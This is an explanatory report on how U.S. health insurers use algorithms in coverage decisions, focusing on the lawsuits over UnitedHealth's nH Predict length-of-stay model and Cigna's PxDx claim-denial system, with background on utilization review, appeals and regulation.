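# Health insurers' use of opaque algorithms to deny care, and the lawsuits over it

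## How a health insurer decides whether to pay for care

Before paying for many of the services doctors order, including almost all expensive ones, health insurers in the United States check whether the patient's plan covers the service and whether the patient needs it. Insurers made these checks before they had software to help, but software now does part of the checking. It ranges from simple rules that sort claims to models that predict how long a patient will need care. Patients and their doctors usually cannot examine these tools, and often nobody tells them that the insurer used one. Since 2023, patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, three of the largest American insurers, over denials they attribute to such software.

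### From the doctor's request to the decision

Suppose an 80-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery, the hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists would help her walk again. Care that follows a hospital stay, in a facility or at home, is called post-acute care. The hospital sends her insurer a request with her diagnosis and supporting notes, and the insurer's review of that request is called prior authorization. Once she is in the facility, the insurer periodically checks whether she still needs to be there to decide whether to keep paying. This is called continued-stay review, or "concurrent review" in much of the literature. After she goes home, the insurer may review the claim again before settling it. When these reviews concern medical need, they are together called utilization review, although state and federal definitions differ, according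 to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

The insurer has no direct access to the patient's medical record and relies on summaries, which non-clinical staff at the hospital or doctor's office often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. That piece describes an article by the law and health policy professor Michelle Mello and three colleagues. Some requests therefore fail because the paperwork lacked detail, regardless of the patient's condition.

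The central test is medical necessity, meaning whether this patient, in this condition, needs this service. Medicare plans affiliated with Centene, a large insurer, decide case by case. They start with federal law and Medicare's coverage rules, and use other criteria only where those rules are incomplete. The test is narrower for a patient already in a nursing facility. Reviewers look at whether her current condition calls for daily skilled nursing or daily therapy, according to *Webinar Questions and Answers* from Acentra, a company that reviews such stays for Medicare. Two patients with the same fracture can get different decisions because one has an infected wound and the other is healing fast, a difference that any tool based on averages has to account for.

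An insurer can also refuse to pay for reasons unrelated to medical need, for instance because the plan excludes the service. The distinction matters legally because almost all state laws on insurers' use of AI concern decisions about medical need, as KFF notes.

Insurers often hire other companies to review requests for care. In June 2024 one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility at 19 Medicare insurers, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). NaviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth, developed nH Predict, a model that forecasts how long a patient will need such care. *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage*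 (Thomas, Daus and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 leaders of insurers, review contractors and home health agencies. Some of the online portals these leaders described apply an algorithm or a set of criteria to decide a request, while others only send the request to a clinical team.

Insurers approve most prior authorization requests. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that private Medicare insurers denied 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million requests they received that year, or 7.7%. A decision to refuse or stop coverage on grounds of medical necessity is called an adverse determination. It is normally signed by a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer or its contractor. One of the main disputes is over how much that physician sees and does before signing.

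### Three types of plan

A patient's rights after a denial depend on the type of plan she has.

Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service and seldom requires prior authorization, or Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the benefits under federal rules. By 2025, 54% of Medicare members were in Medicare Advantage (Shin, 2026, *Health System Integration and Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage*).

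Most Americans of working age get insurance through an employer, and a 1974 federal law, ERISA, governs most of those plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF notes that federal regulators have yet to say what the phrase means when an algorithm takes part. Much turns on who bears the cost of care. In a self-funded plan the employer pays the claims with its own money and typically hires an insurer to administer them. ERISA exempts such plans from most state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in one. (ERISA also limits what a member can claim in court.)

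State-regulated insurance covers the rest of the private market, which includes policies that individuals buy, on or off the Affordable Care Act Marketplaces, and policies that employers buy from insurers for their staff. Employer policies are also subject to ERISA, but the insurer bears the cost and state insurance law applies. A state law on AI in coverage decisions therefore protects members of these plans, but probably not employees of large self-funded companies.

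### Appeals

Medicare Advantage has five levels of appeal, which Medicare.gov's *Appeals in Medicare health plans* describes as follows:

| Level | Who decides | How the appeal gets there | Minimum at stake (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan itself | Patient or doctor files within 65 days of the date on the denial notice | – |
| 2 | Independent Review Entity | Automatically, if the plan upholds any part of its denial | – |
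| 3 | Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, usually an administrative law judge | Patient asks within 60 days | $200 |
| 4 | Medicare Appeals Council | Patient asks within 60 days | – |
| 5 | Federal district court | Patient asks within 60 days | $1,960 |

At each of the first two levels of appeal, the reviewer has 30 days to answer if the patient has not yet had the care, 60 days if the dispute is over payment, and 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health. The second-level reviewer has its own doctors, and a plan that misses its deadline must also forward the case to that reviewer, according to HHS.

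If the woman is already in the nursing facility when her plan decides to stop paying, she has a separate, faster way to appeal. If she appeals in time, her case goes straight to an independent quality organisation instead of the plan, according to *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*, from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. If she misses the deadline, she can still ask the plan for an expedited appeal. She receives the specific reasons for the decision only if she asks for the fast review, according to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she sees them.

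Members of employer plans and of state-regulated plans appeal first to the plan. If that fails, the Affordable Care Act lets them seek an external review by a body independent of the plan. They generally have to ask for this review, so a tired or sick patient who stops after the first refusal never gets an outside opinion. In the Marketplaces, for example, upheld denials do not go to an outside reviewer automatically, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

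### What a fixed payment rewards

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. The insurer keeps the unspent money as profit or uses it to lower premiums and add benefits. Post-acute care is an obvious place to look for savings. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid on average $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for one in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). When a plan pays a facility by the day, it saves money with each day it cuts from a stay. Insurers that sell state-regulated policies have a similar incentive, because they set premiums before they know what claims they will have to pay. In a self-funded plan, the employer keeps the savings.

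One plan executive told Thomas and colleagues that post-acute care generally requires authorization because it costs more, for the member as well as for the plan. Other executives said they needed to guard against providers who abuse the system. A few disliked the practice altogether, and one called it "a crude way" of managing care. The fixed payment also gives insurers some reason to keep paying for care, since a patient who leaves a facility too early may end up back in hospital at the insurer's expense.

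KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. An insurer that expects few appeals loses little by reversing the denials that people do contest. It may even prefer to reverse them, because losing before the independent reviewer would hurt the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF suggests this as one possible explanation for the high reversal rates, but nobody has shown that insurers reason this way.

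Shin offers some indirect evidence that incentives shape the amount of review. She compared Medicare Advantage plans tied to hospital systems, where the insurer and provider partly share finances, with plans without such ties. In 2023, a typical member of a hospital-affiliated plan needed prior authorization in 51% of service categories, compared with 82% for a typical member of other plans. For skilled nursing facilities, though, the gap was only three to five percentage points. Her descriptive comparison cannot show that ownership caused the difference, and it excludes UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer in the market, because of flaws in its reported data. Still, it suggests that plans review expensive care no matter who owns them.

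### Rules, predictions and programs that read

People on both sides of this dispute use "algorithm" and "AI" loosely, for tools that work in quite different ways.

A fixed rule is a set of instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as "do not pay if the claim lists this procedure and none of these diagnoses." It gives the same result for the same claim every time, and anyone who has the rule can check that result by hand. Insurers used such rules and decision trees long before the current interest in AI.

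A statistical model derives its rule from the records of past patients by finding the patterns that best predict some outcome, such as the number of days in a facility or whether a reviewer would approve a request. One insurer told state regulators that its tool, from the vendor Cohere, compares a patient's attributes with past authorizations that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the request meets the medical-necessity standard, and approves the request if the probability passes a set threshold. A model trained on an insurer's past decisions will repeat the bad ones, and it cannot account for information that nobody recorded. Stanford Health Policy notes, for example, that tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on whether anyone is at home to help.

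A language model is trained on large amounts of text and can read and write prose. In utilization review, it is well suited to paperwork such as extracting the relevant findings from a faxed chart, summarising a doctor's notes or drafting a letter. It can miss a line in the record or state something that is not there, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice. Vendors often combine all three types, using a language model to extract the facts and a fixed rule or a statistical model to act on them.

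### Three sources of opacity

A patient who cannot find out why her insurer refused to pay has little to argue against. A tool is opaque when the people it affects cannot examine its output, which can happen for three separate reasons.

One reason an algorithm can be opaque is complexity. A statistical model may combine so many factors that even its developers cannot follow how one patient's data produced one number, so giving the patient the code would not help her. An interpretable model, simple enough for a person to trace from input to output, might help. Failing that, a second method might provide a post-hoc explanation, produced after the model has given its result.

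A tool can also be opaque because the insurer or its vendor treats it as confidential business property, in which case the patient cannot see even a one-line rule. The remedy is to give outsiders access. Texas, for example, allows its insurance commissioner to inspect an automated utilization review system at any time, and a court can order a company to hand over documents in discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a lawsuit.

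The last problem is non-disclosure, when a denial doesn't mention that software was used. The remedy is to require notice. KFF cites Utah, which requires those who use AI in utilization review to disclose it to the public, the state regulator, the doctors in their network and each member.

Each of these remedies addresses a different problem. A notice that the insurer used AI does not make a complex model easier to understand, and a simple model does not help patients if the insurer keeps it secret. Much of the disagreement over "transparency" in coverage decisions arises because people propose a remedy for one of these problems and critics object that it does not solve the others.

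### How common the tools are

The best count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. Sixteen states required large health insurers to answer a questionnaire by January 2025, and 78 of the 93 companies (84%) said they used AI or machine learning. That figure, which articles about denials often cite, covers any use in any part of the health insurance business, including marketing and fraud detection, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

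The definition also counted ordinary regression, a statistical method far older than the current AI boom, as machine learning, but it excluded scorecards that turn a patient's characteristics into a decision by a fixed formula. An insurer could therefore deny claims in bulk with a simple rule and truthfully not report it as machine learning.

Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, summarised the answers for his fellow regulators. The table, based on his *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), shows how many insurers were using AI to review prior authorization requests, planning to, or exploring it.

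| Type of policy | Insurers selling it | To approve requests | To deny requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

Of the nine insurers in the individual market that answered yes on using AI to deny prior authorizations, four had a tool in use and five were still at the research stage. The survey's executive summary nevertheless says that 12% of companies "use" AI for these denials, when about 5% did. Its figure of 71% (54 insurers) for "utilization management" can also mislead, because most of those insurers named activities such as wellness programs and preventing readmissions. Only 14 named concurrent review, which can end a nursing facility stay.

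These low numbers may understate how much AI influences denials. Several insurers told NAIC that their tools may only approve a request or pass it to a person, who makes any denial. An insurer could say this even if that person sees a model's prediction and nearly always follows it. The answers are also self-reported and sometimes inconsistent. When asked about prior authorization as a whole, only 18 companies reported using AI, but 29 reported using it for approvals in the individual market alone.

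Newer figures mostly measure enthusiasm for AI rather than its use. *93% of health plan executives expect AI to ease prior authorization*, published by Becker's in January 2026, describes a Deloitte survey of more than 100 health care leaders, only some of whom were insurance executives. CMS had just cut the standard time limit for Medicare Advantage decisions from 14 days to seven, which gives insurers another reason to automate. The NAIC survey did not cover self-funded employer plans or Medicare Advantage, which is the subject of the suits over nH Predict.

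## nH Predict: from a predicted length of stay to the end of coverage

NaviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members in July 2019, and has since used nH Predict to forecast how long they will stay in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth and the patients suing it agree that naviHealth's staff use the forecast, but disagree about whether the forecast determines when the insurer stops paying.

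Most of what the public knows about the tool comes from two reporters and the company. Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023), of the health news site STAT, published four articles based on internal documents and interviews with current and former naviHealth employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group gives its side in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in court that February with sworn statements by naviHealth managers.

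### From the patient's chart to a predicted discharge date

A care coordinator starts by typing in the patient's main diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions from drop-down menus about what the patient can do. Ross and Herman describe a coordinator doing this for a man in his eighties who had a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The questions included how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The model also uses the patient's age and living situation.

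The software compares these answers with a database of about six million past patients, which naviHealth built over many years from facilities' reports on patients' care and how they fared. It bases its estimates on similar patients in the database. For the man with the broken shoulder, the coordinator had an estimated stay of 17 days within minutes.

The results fill a six-page report. According to UnitedHealth Group, they cover the function a patient can expect to regain, the intensity of therapy, the length of the stay, the risk of a return to hospital, the caregiver help the patient will need after discharge, and where similar patients went when they left. A coordinator who has this information early can arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves. Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what a patient was likely to need, but they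 objected to how managers used the estimated length of stay.

That estimate is a single figure, often with a decimal. It was 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, and 13.2 days for a patient whose case a nursing home association described to the Senate. An average of past stays can be given to any number of decimal places, but they don't show how much one patient's recovery may differ from that average.

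Former employees said that naviHealth staff ran the model while a patient was still in hospital, to gauge what kind of care she would need next, and again when she reached the nursing facility. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023 and now runs it only once a patient is in a skilled nursing facility. The database holds only stays in such facilities, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the model for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. If so, the model is not the reason when the insurer refuses to send a patient to a rehabilitation hospital.

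### What outsiders know about the model

Both accounts describe a comparison model, which finds past patients similar to the new one and shows what happened to them. Such a model can be fairly easy to explain, because the insurer could show a patient's doctor which characteristics the model matched on, how many patients it found and how widely their stays varied.

NaviHealth has not published enough detail about nH Predict for outsiders to tell how simple it is. They do not know how it measures similarity between patients, or how much weight it gives to living alone compared with having diabetes, for example. Ross and Herman report that the projected stay rests on an average, and naviHealth's training material calls the comparison "severity-adjusted", but neither description includes the company's method of calculation. The documented opacity comes mostly from secrecy, and nobody has shown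 that the model is too complex for a person to follow.

When Ross and Herman asked about the database, a spokesperson said it covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes their location and "social vulnerability", but declined to say more about its sources. The company could not point to any peer-reviewed study comparing the model's predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients. Amanda Ford, who arranges rehabilitation for patients leaving a Massachusetts hospital, said insurers answer requests for an explanation with "That's proprietary." Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often finds the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

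Even a lawsuit may not give plaintiffs access to the model itself. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and its designers' goals for it, but not its data, rules or source code. The plaintiffs will have to judge the model largely from what people at the company wrote about it.

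The length of a past stay is a poor measure of what a patient needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether the family can help, whether the home has stairs and whether the patient can afford to stay. In a database of stays, a woman who left after 12 days because her money ran out would look like someone who needed 12 days. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni raised a problem that better data would not fix: patients' conditions often change suddenly during their care, and nobody can know at admission what will happen later.

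### How UnitedHealth came to own it

The model is older than naviHealth. A small analytics company called SeniorMetrix had an algorithm for post-acute care when Tom Scully came across it, around the time the Affordable Care Act was taking effect. Scully, who had run Medicare under George W. Bush and helped create Medicare Advantage, was by then a partner at a private equity firm. He bought the company for $6 million, renamed it naviHealth and raised another $50 million.

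NaviHealth offered to manage the care of a Medicare Advantage insurer's members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital, and to take a share of any savings. Savings were possible because, as Ross and Herman note, nursing homes had for decades profited by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or did not get. Many experts also think such patients often do better at home.

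By the summer of 2015, naviHealth was managing post-acute care for more than two million people. Cardinal Health, a health care conglomerate, paid $410 million for it that year, and the private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice paid $1.3 billion in 2018. NaviHealth had been working for UnitedHealth's plans for ten months when UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020, in a deal valued at $2.5 billion, and placed it in Optum, its health services division.

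NaviHealth kept its other clients after the sale, including many regional insurers and Humana, UnitedHealth's main competitor in Medicare Advantage. This is why patients have sued Humana over a tool that belongs to UnitedHealth. In 2023, Ross and Herman put the total membership of the plans naviHealth served at more than 15 million, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

In a 2022 paper, Patrick Conway, who oversaw naviHealth at Optum, and several colleagues reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. UnitedHealth would not tell STAT what that came to in dollars. STAT's reporters estimated several hundred million dollars a year, based on enrollment, typical costs and national rates of use. The savings could have come from sending people home when they were ready, sending them home too early, or both, and the total doesn't show which.

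The company changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues), but the court papers still use the old name.

### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth Group describes a process in which people make every decision. About 2,000 nurses and therapists review cases for naviHealth. About 460 handle prior authorization, and 1,500 are care coordinators who follow patients already in a facility. The nurses and therapists can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks.

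In this account, nH Predict helps the coordinator plan the patient's discharge and choose the date of the next continued-stay review, although she sets the final schedule by her own clinical judgment. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company has held this position since the first press reports, and a naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the algorithm is not used to make coverage decisions.

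UnitedHealth's lawyers claim more than their own witness does. They write that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and cite a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president. Druga says that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. But she also says that, from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing facility care to a medical director. Only medical directors can deny care, so staff were running the report for exactly those requests that might be denied. Druga does not say whether the directors read it, or why naviHealth dropped this step.

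In June 2019, two days before Frances Walter's insurer issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month recorded that she could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Her case is good evidence that the tool's estimate was used in a denial. But it is weak evidence of how medical directors treat UnitedHealth's members today, because Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

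### What managers told the staff

Ross and Herman found in naviHealth's internal documents that in 2022, managers set care coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023, they narrowed the margin to less than 1%. Former coordinators said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

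In their original *Complaint* (2023), Gene Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs say that the company set targets to keep stays "within 1% of the days projected". Ross and Herman, who obtained a document that sets the target variance at "<1% overall", explain that the company calculated it across a coordinator's caseload, not for each patient. If the model projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the ten together could stay no more than 101, but one of them could stay far longer than projected if others left early.

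NaviHealth confirmed that the 1% target existed. A spokesperson said that it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that managers did not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. The spokesperson also said that supervisors would look into the reasons if a coordinator missed the target.

The former coordinators remembered the target as the number that mattered. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one STAT named, said that when one patient's discharge was overdue, a manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to "butt bump" up and down his stairs. The patient was a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery. NaviHealth fired Lynch in early 2023, she says for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for falling behind on paperwork. A dismissed employee may well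 have a grievance, and three former coordinators cannot speak for more than a thousand, but the target also appears in the company's documents.

In one training document, managers also told coordinators to bring up the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Another document, updated soon after the 2020 purchase, covered how to respond if a nurse objected that a patient was not safe to leave. Coordinators were to reply that the projection came from similar patients around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said that the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The reply also left the nursing home to prove that its patient was an exception to the average of a comparison group it could not see.

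Coordinators could still recommend more time, and some did. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained to one another that medical directors were ending coverage for patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. According to the algorithm, two of those patients could go home while they still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. NaviHealth said it was not aware of these complaints.

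### How a forecast can shape a denial

Even if everything in UnitedHealth's filing is true and no medical director has ever looked at an nH Predict report, the forecast could still affect when patients lose coverage, because it helps set the date of the review. A patient can lose coverage only when someone reviews her case. If the model projects 17 days, the coordinator is likely to gather the records and ask whether the patient still qualifies at about day 17. If it had projected 25, the review might have come a week later, when the patient was stronger and the decision mattered less. A medical director may apply Medicare's criteria carefully at each review, but the forecast has still influenced how often and how early he is asked to decide.

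It can also influence which cases reach the medical director. A coordinator who approves another week adds seven days to her caseload total. If she refers the case to him instead, he makes the decision, including any denial.

In an invented example, ten patients have the same diagnosis and similar scores, and the model projects the same stay for each, equal to the average stay they will turn out to need. If staff treat that average as a deadline, coverage ends too soon for the patients who need longer.

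| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of care needed | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 37 |
| Days lost if coverage ends at day 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 19 |

The ten patients need 180 days in total, an average of 18, so a forecast of 18 days is exactly right for the group. Six are ready to leave before day 18, so ending coverage then would not affect them. The other four would lose 32 days of coverage in all, and more than half of that loss would fall on patient J, the sickest. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't justify a tool if staff use the average as a cutoff.

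In the same example, 1% of one patient's projected 18 days is about four hours, an absurdly small margin for recovery from a broken hip. Across all ten patients, the 1% target allows 1.8 days beyond the projected 180. If they all stay exactly as long as they need, they use 180 days and the coordinator meets her target, so the target does not in itself require discharging anyone too early.

The target leaves very little room for bad luck. One coordinator told STAT that she had 27 patients at a time, and as many as 40 in one recent week. If 27 patients came at random from a population like the ten above, more than 40% of the time their combined stay would exceed the projection by more than 1%, even if the model were perfect and the coordinator did nothing wrong. She can't make patients heal faster, so to get back under the target she has to press for earlier discharges or refer more cases for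 possible denial. Such luck evens out over a whole company, so the target would be more reasonable if naviHealth applied it only to the company as a whole. But Ross and Herman describe a presentation that showed month by month how employees were doing against it.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears to. Counting short stays also means that a patient's return to hospital improves the coordinator's score. In a caseload of 27 patients projected to stay 18 days each, one who goes back to hospital on day 3 leaves 15 days unused, about three times the coordinator's 1% allowance.

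Cutting stays short could also lower later forecasts. If coverage ended at day 18 for everyone in the example and no one stayed longer, the recorded stays would average 14.8 days. A model trained on those records would project about 15 days for the next ten patients, even if they needed just as much care. It is not known whether this has happened with nH Predict. NaviHealth has said that its database includes Medicare Advantage members, but it has not said whether the database includes stays that naviHealth itself ended, or whether it corrects for them.

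Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3, after surgery. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. According to records that STAT obtained, the algorithm projected a stay of 15 days, to about August 18. The notice ending her coverage came a couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, when staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost two appeals, stayed until late October and ran up a bill of almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and should pay in full.

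Some cases fit the idea of a rigid deadline less well. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was in a Connecticut nursing facility in 2022 after brain surgery. His wife, Gloria, said that naviHealth called with a discharge date of July 4 before the facility's staff had evaluated him. (The company says its policy is to run the algorithm after that evaluation.) naviHealth then backed away from the date, and the denials did not start until July 23. Gloria Bent won two appeals, but a third denial followed within days of the second victory, and she lost that appeal. The repeated denials, more than the original date, wore the family down. Her husband went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

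A former coordinator told Ross and Herman that the repetition was deliberate. She said a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal so that naviHealth could start another review, which almost always led to another denial. Managers also tracked how many appeals each coordinator's patients filed. NaviHealth said that circumstances change between reviews, for example when someone installs a wheelchair ramp at the patient's home, and that it sometimes disagrees with the outside reviewer. Either account could be true of a given patient, and in both cases a successful appeal secures coverage only until the next review.

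Some of naviHealth's restrictions came from fixed, written rules rather than the model. Until November 2023, these rules listed the requests that front-line reviewers could not approve and had to send to a medical director. The list covered most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home, patients whose dementia affected their therapy, and patients with wounds. A current and a former employee said that the medical directors denied most of these requests. NaviHealth disputed that description, said it did not know its own denial rates, and said that complex cases need a physician. The rules were easy to understand, but the company did not show them to patients, so a patient affected by them might easily have blamed an algorithm.

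### Gene Lokken

The lead plaintiff in the Minnesota lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who had a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan. His family says he was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. They say UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation in a nursing facility after about 19 days, and that they paid for his care themselves from then on.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken entered hospital that May, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that appeals were filed for him and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial. It says it lacks the knowledge to confirm or deny most of the family's other allegations, a standard response that counts as a denial.

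Other plaintiffs make similar allegations. Emma Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* (2026) recounts those of Carol Clemens, who entered a nursing facility in December 2023 after a life-threatening collapse. Ten days later, when she could not eat solid food or walk without assistance, UnitedHealth gave notice that it would stop paying, although her doctor had prescribed a stay of at least three more weeks. She appealed, lost the next day and went home on January 3. Three days later, she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed.

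If these accounts are accurate, both patients lost coverage while they still needed care. That alone would not show that nH Predict contributed, since a medical director can misjudge a case without using an algorithm. The most useful missing fact in Lokken's case is the length of stay that the model predicted. If it was close to 19 days, his case would resemble Frances Walter's. If it was 40, his coverage ended long before the predicted date, and his family would need another explanation. UnitedHealth does not give the figure in its answer, but it handed over the named plaintiffs' administrative records in August 2025, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may already know it.

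## PxDx and other automated systems that deny claims in bulk

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a bill and makes no forecast about the patient. Cigna has used it to refuse payment for hundreds of thousands of tests and treatments that patients had already had. PxDx became widely known in March 2023, when *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the company's doctors were turning down claims without opening the patients' files. The article, published by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drew on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna executives.

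### How PxDx works

After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. For each procedure on the PxDx list, Cigna has chosen the diagnoses that it thinks justify the procedure. If the patient's diagnosis is one of them, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs off on flagged claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to do 50. The patient then gets a letter, with the medical director's signature, saying that the service was not "medically necessary".

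Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, developed PxDx after Cigna brought him in to find savings in 2010. He had already built something similar at UnitedHealthcare. Normally, a nurse screens a doubtful claim and a medical director reviews it. Former executives said a denial could cost the insurer a few hundred dollars to process. Paying small bills was therefore cheaper than questioning them. PxDx removed most of that cost, so Cigna could refuse claims it used to pay.

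In 2014, Cigna decided to add a test for nerve damage to its PxDx list. The test costs a few hundred dollars, and Cigna had been paying for it without review, whatever the diagnosis. Officials estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". That is roughly $135 saved per denial, less than an ordinary denial cost to process. If these estimates were right, denying the claims made financial sense only because no one would review them individually.

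In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 890 of the 17,800 patients denied coverage for the nerve test. The other 95% of denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, so the three accounted for most of the denials.

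The reporters took the average from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. They have not shown the calculation, but *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), a later article, describes Cigna's monthly "dashboards" for January and February 2022. These listed how many cases of each type a medical director had handled and gave each type a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took to reach a decision, while former medical directors said it was the most time they were supposed to spend. On either account, a handle time applied to a type of task, and nobody timed individual claims.

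Cigna told the reporters that their copy of the dashboard was inaccurate but would not say how. The reporters had tested the copy by recalculating each doctor's score, multiplying cases by handle times and dividing by hours worked. Their results matched the dashboard for 87% of the doctors and came within a point or two for all but one of the rest. A badly garbled copy would be unlikely to match so closely.

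A doctor who signs 50 denials in one minute averages 1.2 seconds per claim, even if the doctor looks at none of them. At that rate, the director's 121,000 denials would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week, out of two months. Even if the true average were ten times as high, 12 seconds would not be enough to read a patient's records.

The same dashboards listed four minutes as the time allowed for a prior authorization request. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx claims would have taken 20,000 hours to review, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and called it inefficient.

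Some doctors found even four minutes too short. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director for more than 15 years, reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. She told Rucker and Armstrong that she had caught serious errors, such as a recommendation to refuse an ultrasound of the neck when the patient had injured a hip. In October 2020, her managers told her to raise her dashboard score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expects thorough and objective reviews. Her cases did not go through PxDx, so her account concerns how Cigna treated speed in general.

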